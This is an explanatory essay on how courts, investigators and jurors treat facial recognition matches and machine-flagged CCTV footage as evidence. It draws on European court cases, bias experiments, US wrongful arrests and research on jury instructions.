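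For the burglary, *Yalçınkaya* supports giving the defence the two clips, the search settings, the results and a way to have the link tested. It also requires judges to address specific objections, such as that the tool had never been tested on night footage. The court has not so far required interpretable models, so it does not rule out the well-tested but opaque methods that Durán and colleagues defend.

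*Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019) is relevant to footage that nobody has watched. Prosecutors in a banking case had used software to search a huge collection of documents. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had not withheld material whose contents they did not know themselves. But it said that the defence should have a chance to help set the criteria for what might be relevant, and that refusing the defence further searches of the documents the software had tagged would in principle raise a fairness problem. It found no breach on this point, partly because the defendants had not asked a court to order such access. A defence lawyer faced with 240 hours of video should therefore formally ask for a search for other people near the jeweller's door, and keep a record of any refusal.

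### Glukhin: facial recognition that the police did not record

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him within days and arrested him in the metro. A court relied partly on screenshots and metro CCTV to fine him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of his demonstration.

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the applicant said that the police had used facial recognition both to identify and to locate him. He could not prove this because Russian law did not require the police to record its use or tell him about it. The European Court of Human Rights still accepted his account, taking into account that the police had identified him quickly and that the government had neither clearly denied using the technology nor offered another explanation.

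The judgment's most useful point for a defendant who suspects an undisclosed search is that the state's failure to keep a record should not automatically count in its favour. This is a much better starting point for the defendant than the American rule in *Youngblood*, which requires proof of bad faith.

In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights found that using facial recognition against a peaceful protester for a minor offence violated his rights to privacy and free expression. It called for detailed rules and strong safeguards, particularly for live facial recognition. But it did not rule on whether his trial had been fair or whether the software was accurate. Under the court's earlier case law, using evidence obtained in breach of the right to privacy does not necessarily make a trial unfair. *Glukhin* therefore supports limiting police facial recognition searches more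 than it supports excluding their results from evidence.

### How national courts have dealt with flagged footage

A French case shows how little explanation a court may demand when police use facial recognition software to find a suspect. In 2019 a court in Lyon tried a man, known in reports as Mr H., for theft from a logistics company. Police had searched the national criminal records database for a face from surveillance footage. The software returned about 200 possible suspects, and police selected Mr H. from among them. His lawyer asked how the system had compiled the list. The court refused the request, convicted Mr H. and sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

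If the face search was important to the conviction, that result is hard to reconcile with *Yalçınkaya*, decided four years later. Free evaluation allowed the judges to rely on their own comparison of the man with the footage. But the software had already picked him because he resembled the person in the footage, so their comparison was weaker evidence than it may have seemed.

French law is stricter about some newer tools. A law of May 2023 allowed experimental use of software that detects events such as crowd surges or abandoned objects in live video. Under that law, an alert alone cannot justify an individual decision or an act of prosecution. An officer has to look at the footage, which can then become evidence. In January 2025, an administrative court in Grenoble held that the town of Moirans had unlawfully used BriefCam, the video synopsis and search software. The court was reviewing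 the town's surveillance powers and did not decide whether recordings found with the software could be used in a criminal trial.

A closer example of machine-flagged footage used as proof comes from Germany, though it involved a driving offence and not a crime. Police in Rhineland-Palatinate tested Monocam, a camera whose software flags drivers who seem to be holding a phone. An officer then checks the photograph. In March 2023 a local court in Trier held that the police had no adequate legal basis for filming every passing driver, but it still used the photograph and upheld the penalty. The software's error rate mattered little, because the judge could look for the phone in the photograph.

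Even then, checking by eye can fail. Tim Hansen, a Dutch driver, reported receiving a €380 fine from the same kind of camera. An officer had confirmed the flag, but Hansen said he had only been scratching his head.

German courts have a separate doctrine for machine results that nobody can check by eye. Since 1993 they have accepted readings from a *standardised measurement procedure*, such as an approved speed camera, without asking how the device works. The judgment usually needs to state only the procedure, the reading and the allowance for error, unless there are specific signs of a fault. Official testing of the device takes the place of an explanation of how it works, much as supporters of validation recommend.

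The defence must be able to look for signs of error. In November 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a driver accused of speeding was entitled to existing measurement data that the authorities held outside the case file, as long as it was connected with the accusation and relevant to the defence. The lower courts had refused him access because he had not pointed to a specific error, although he needed the data to find one. British sub-postmasters faced the same problem with the Horizon accounting system. In 2023 the Constitutional Court declared inadmissible complaints by drivers caught by speed cameras that had not stored the raw data, so the right has been of little use where the data was never kept.

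German courts call a procedure standardised if it can be expected to give the same result under the same conditions. The tool that links cameras 7 and 31 could literally meet that description, since it will return 0.93 every time it compares the same files. But no official body has tested and approved it for identifying people at night, so a court should not treat it as standardised. If an expert uses a non-standardised method, the judgment must normally set out the facts and reasoning behind the expert's conclusion in enough detail for an appeal court to check them. A judge who relied on the score of 0.93 alone would struggle to provide that detail.

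## How investigators, judges and jurors treat machine output

Police forces often answer worries about false matches by saying that a person checks every result. The EU's AI Act requires such a check for some systems, and the EU Court of Justice relied on one when it upheld the screening of air passengers. In experiments, though, people who only compare the two faces make many mistakes, and sometimes do worse than the software alone. Checking a match against other evidence, such as an alibi, works much better, but the police usually skipped that step in the known wrongful arrests.

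Two kinds of bias can weaken the check. *Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a machine, as when a detective accepts the link between cameras 7 and 31 because the score is 0.93. *Contextual bias* is the tendency to see what other information has led you to expect. A detective who knows that the man on camera 31 has a burglary conviction may imagine a limp or notice one he would otherwise have missed.

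### Why lookalikes are hard to tell apart

Suppose one stranger in 10,000 looks so much like the burglar that a reviewer would mistake him for the burglar. A reviewer who compares the burglar with one random stranger will almost never make this mistake. But a gallery of a million photographs contains about 100 such men, and a good face search puts them at the top of its list. If the burglar himself is not in the gallery, every face on the list could fool the reviewer.

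*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports the first published test of people using lists of possible matches from a working face recognition system. Software compared real passport application photographs with more than a million others and returned the eight most similar. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one lookalike with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not in the list. In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45 percent of the adult applicants and 39 percent of the children.

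A second experiment compared three groups, with 18 seconds for each list.

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained participants | 48 | 48% |
| Passport staff who used the software at work | 24 | 48% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69% |

Years of service had no measurable effect on accuracy, and individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent. The specialists picked the wrong person less often than the others did but missed the right one about as often. There were only seven specialists, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, as is whether it came from training or natural ability.

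The adult applicants' two photographs were taken almost ten years apart on average, which made the right person harder to recognise. This gap cannot explain the errors on lists without the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the software's ability to find close lookalikes among millions of faces. In an earlier experiment, where people chose the lookalikes from a much smaller set, the error rate was about 30 percent.

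Face search has improved greatly since 2015, so the right person is now much more likely to be at the top of the list if the gallery includes him. If it does not, better software will probably find closer lookalikes and make the reviewer's task harder.

Passport photographs are also far clearer than most CCTV. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) tested people on very small images of faces. When the eyes were ten pixels apart, participants were right 50.7 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. At five pixels, they were right 35.9 percent of the time. Their average confidence was still 77 percent at ten pixels and 71 percent at five. An officer's confidence about a face from the alley camera is therefore poor evidence that the officer is right.

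### How scores and other people's opinions affect a reviewer

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports an experiment in which 149 Americans, recruited online, compared a suspect's face from a real surveillance camera with three candidates. None of the candidates was the suspect. In one task, each candidate came with a randomly assigned score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the suspect, rating his resemblance 4.2 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the candidate with the lowest score. But the scores did not affect whom they chose, and each candidate received about a third of the identifications.

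In the other task, the random information was about the candidates' lives. Of the participants who identified someone, 51 percent chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26 percent chose the man who had supposedly been in prison at the time of the crime, and 23 percent chose the man who had served in the Coast Guard.

These results do not show that background information is more dangerous than a score. All the faces in the first task were white and all those in the second were Black, so the difficulty of the faces may explain the difference. Participants also paid little attention, and only 21 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen. The most worrying result, which does not depend on either bias, is that 74 percent of participants in the first task and 57 percent in the second identified an innocent man.

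Similarity scores had no clear effect on accuracy in an Italian experiment either. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) gave 180 untrained people ten lists of fifty faces, modelled on the output of the Italian police's system. One group saw no scores, one saw scores, and one saw scores but was told to ignore them. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. Among people who viewed the faces one at a time, those told to ignore the scores made about 47 side-by-side comparisons with the target, against 27 in each of the other groups, but were no more accurate.

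Another person's decision can also sway a reviewer. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025), 195 online participants watched short CCTV-style corridor videos and then judged whether a photograph showed the same man. Before some of the photographs, they read that a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had already reached a decision.

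| What participants read | Correct when it was the same man | Correct when it was a different man |
|---|---|---|
| The expert said the faces matched | 84% | 76% |
| No expert had seen them | 82% | 79% |
| The expert said they did not match | 76% | 83% |

The wrong verdicts lowered participants' accuracy by a few percentage points. Compared with no verdict, the drop was statistically clear only when the expert wrongly said that the faces did not match. Participants who were better at recognising faces were no less susceptible, although only one of them was good enough to count as a super-recogniser.

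Experiments with machine verdicts show a similar pattern. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) found that people had more trouble overruling a wrong label than reaching the right answer without a label. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), software improved people's accuracy, but they did consistently worse with it than the software did alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs of faces that most people find easy.

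These results are a reason not to treat a second look at the faces as strong confirmation. If the software is better than the reviewer at comparing faces, the reviewer adds little by repeating the comparison. A detective can add information that the software cannot provide, such as where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

### Wrongful arrests after face searches

By spring 2026, Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, had counted fourteen people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a false face match. Two later reports bring the number to at least sixteen. One concerns Alain Vizcay Osorio, the Kentucky man whom a federal judge allowed to sue in November, and the other, Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026), concerns a Florida father. The Federation of American Scientists'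 *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gave a lower figure of at least nine in March 2026.

None of these figures can show how often face searches lead to wrongful arrests, because nobody knows how many searches the police run. Most of the known cases also involve people who could prove their innocence. An innocent person with no alibi who pleaded guilty would probably not be counted.

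In many of the cases, the police had or could easily have obtained evidence against the match:

| Person arrested | What should have raised doubts |
|---|---|
| Michael Oliver, Detroit | His arms were covered in tattoos, unlike the suspect's |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | She was eight months pregnant |
| Trevis Williams, New York | He was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect |
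| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else |
| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma | She had never been to Maryland, where the crimes took place |

Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after detectives relied on the match and on their own impression that she looked like the woman in the bank's footage.

In at least seven of Yu and Wessler's cases, a witness picked the innocent person from a set of photographs. This is weak confirmation when software has supplied a lookalike. In a Florida case, a man named Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles away, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. But two witnesses picked him out, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*.

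The case against Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis involved a poor image, a false facial recognition match and a flawed investigation. According to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), a detective searched with a blurred image of an attacker in a hood and surgical mask, although the system's manual called for a high-quality picture. The victim, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing, first rejected Gatlin's photograph and pointed to another man. He chose Gatlin after a detective encouraged him to imagine the two men in stocking caps. Gatlin spent more than a year in jail. A judge threw out the identification after watching a recording of it, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

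In another case, a face search correctly identified Jason Vernau in a bank's footage, but he was cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. He spent three days in jail in Miami over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. A bank investigator had sent the police the wrong clip, and the police checked neither the time of the transaction nor his accounts. Neither a perfect algorithm nor an explanation of how it worked would have helped him.

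The Washington Post found that 15 of the 23 police departments with sufficiently detailed records had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. These departments were not a random sample, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. One of them was in Florence, Kentucky, whose police also arrested Osorio; the local prosecutor defended letting officers "use common sense". According to ID Tech, Osorio's complaint says the department's policy treated a match only as a lead. A written policy evidently has little effect unless someone, such as the judge who signs the warrant, asks what other evidence there is.

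### Judges and jurors watching video

Judges can disagree about what an ordinary video shows. Sabatino gives the example of *Scott v. Harris* (2007), in which the US Supreme Court watched police footage of a car chase. Eight justices thought the fleeing driver had put the public in great danger. Justice Stevens, who dissented, saw a man who used his turn signal and generally drove safely. Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the footage to 1,350 Americans. Most agreed with the majority, but opinions varied with their politics, values and background.

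The way lawyers present a video can also affect how viewers interpret it. *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) found that viewers of real footage of a fatal shooting thought the gunman had acted more deliberately when they saw it in slow motion. Showing the footage at both regular and slow speed reduced the effect but did not remove it. Courts still allow slow motion, and New Jersey's supreme court upheld its use at a jury's request in *State v. Knight* (2024).

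Jurors may not realise how much others have shaped the footage they see. *The camera never lies* (Jones and Brookman, 2023) drew on a study of 44 British murder investigations, in which police and barristers on both sides carefully selected and edited footage. Some officers decided against using an expert because they were confident in their own interpretation. The study did not test jurors, but it suggests that they may have trouble working out how a compilation was edited.

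### Whether jurors can tell good machine evidence from bad

No published experiment seems to have tested whether jurors judge a match between figures in video differently when it comes from software rather than a human expert. Research on other tasks gives conflicting predictions. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm. *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate. Jurors may therefore trust a match too much if they hear only about the match, or reject a tool that is usually right if they hear about one striking error.

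Researchers have studied the effect of stated error rates more, mainly with older kinds of forensic evidence. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, gave 897 online mock jurors written testimony about either a fingerprint match or a new method of comparing voices. Information about errors reduced guilty votes in the fingerprint case but not in the voice case, where jurors were already more sceptical. The effect of this information seems to depend on how reliable jurors already thought the method was. Jurors who assume that face recognition is nearly infallible may need to hear an error rate more than those who already distrust it.

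Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020), in *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence*, told online mock jurors how well an examiner had done in tests with known answers. A poor record reduced convictions, and cross-examination about it reduced them further, while a good record did not increase them. This suggests cross-examination works when the defence has a specific weakness to expose. It would achieve much less against a detective who knows nothing about the tool.

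Explanations may not help people notice errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021), people estimated flat prices with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at spotting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct.

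Neither experiment involved jurors or video, and a defence expert can point out a problem that a juror would miss. Still, the experiments suggest that explanations are more useful to the lawyers and experts who test a tool before trial than to the jurors who hear about its match. The mock-juror studies are also limited, because most participants read a short transcript alone, whereas real jurors spend days in court and then deliberate together.

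Judges may not be much better than jurors at setting aside what they have seen. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) found that judges in experiments often could not disregard information they were legally required to ignore, such as a privileged conversation. They did better in some situations, including when they had to decide whether the police had good enough reason for a search and already knew what it had found. In a trial without a jury, the judge who excludes a match may also have to decide whether the defendant is guilty.

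### Better procedures for reviewers

Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores from reviewers and shuffling the candidates. The best support for shuffling comes from a 2012 experiment in which researchers randomly reordered the results of fingerprint searches. Examiners spent more time on the print at the top and matched it more often, whether or not it was the right one. The evidence for hiding scores is weaker, and a score from good software contains useful information. A reviewer could record a decision before seeing the score, then record any change after seeing it. Naser and colleagues' results suggest that telling reviewers to ignore a visible score is a poor substitute for hiding it.

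The two studies support different layouts. Stewart and Kukucka suggest showing candidates one at a time, as many experts advise for eyewitnesses. But Naser and colleagues' participants were right 67 percent of the time with a grid of faces and 57 percent with single faces. The grid also seemed to produce fewer false identifications when the target was absent. However, these participants first memorised a face for five seconds, whereas a detective keeps the picture on the screen. Neither layout therefore has enough support to become a rule.

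A second reviewer should not know the first one's decision, given Curley and colleagues' findings. Even then, two reviewers give less protection than they would if their errors were independent, because the closest lookalikes can fool both. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 30 percent of lookalikes. If their errors were independent, both would accept 9 percent. But if 20 percent of the lookalikes would fool anyone, and each reviewer independently accepts one in eight of the rest, each still accepts 30 percent overall and both accept about 21 percent.

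Reviewers should also write down what they see before they learn anything else, an approach called *linear sequential unmasking*. In the burglary, an analyst would describe the man on camera 7, including his height against the door frame and any marks on the rucksack, before opening the clip from camera 31. She would compare the two clips and record her reasons before learning the score, the man's address or his criminal record. Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that recording a decision first does not necessarily prevent bias. But the record lets the defence see whether the analyst noticed the limp before or after someone told her about it.

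Another of their proposals would measure how often reviewers are wrong. Police could add to the list the faces of people who cannot be guilty, such as people who died before the crime. If a reviewer often picked one of these faces, police would learn, without arresting anyone, that the reviewer is unreliable on such pictures.

None of these procedures would have helped Vernau. The most useful rule for arrests is to require evidence from outside the face comparison, and a photo line-up should not count. A wrongful arrest settlement bars Detroit police from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face search and a line-up. Indiana has a similar protection in law. The extra evidence also has to point to the suspect in particular. A home address near the crime is much weaker support if thousands of other people live nearby.

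### Jury instructions

The draft note to Rule 707 suggests telling jurors that machine output can be wrong. An experiment with eyewitness evidence shows the risk of such a general warning. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, showed 335 mock jurors a 35-minute murder trial with either a strong or a weak identification. A detailed instruction on the weaknesses of eyewitness evidence substantially reduced convictions, but by about the same amount in both versions. Jurors therefore became more doubtful without getting better at telling strong identifications from weak ones.

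Instructions to disregard evidence are not very reliable either. Steblay, Hosch, Culhane and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* and found that inadmissible evidence still influenced verdicts after the judge told jurors to ignore it. Jurors complied better when the judge gave a reason. If a detective tells the jury that "the system matched him", an instruction to disregard it may fail, so the judge should decide before trial what the detective may say.

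If the judge admits a match, an instruction could give jurors the facts that determine its value: how many tracks the tool searched, how many false matches it would be expected to make, and whether its tests used night footage. Jurors could then use the same instruction to weigh a match from a single comparison differently from one found by searching 20,000 tracks. Researchers could test this by giving mock juries both cases and checking whether the instruction reduces convictions mainly in the 20,000-track case.
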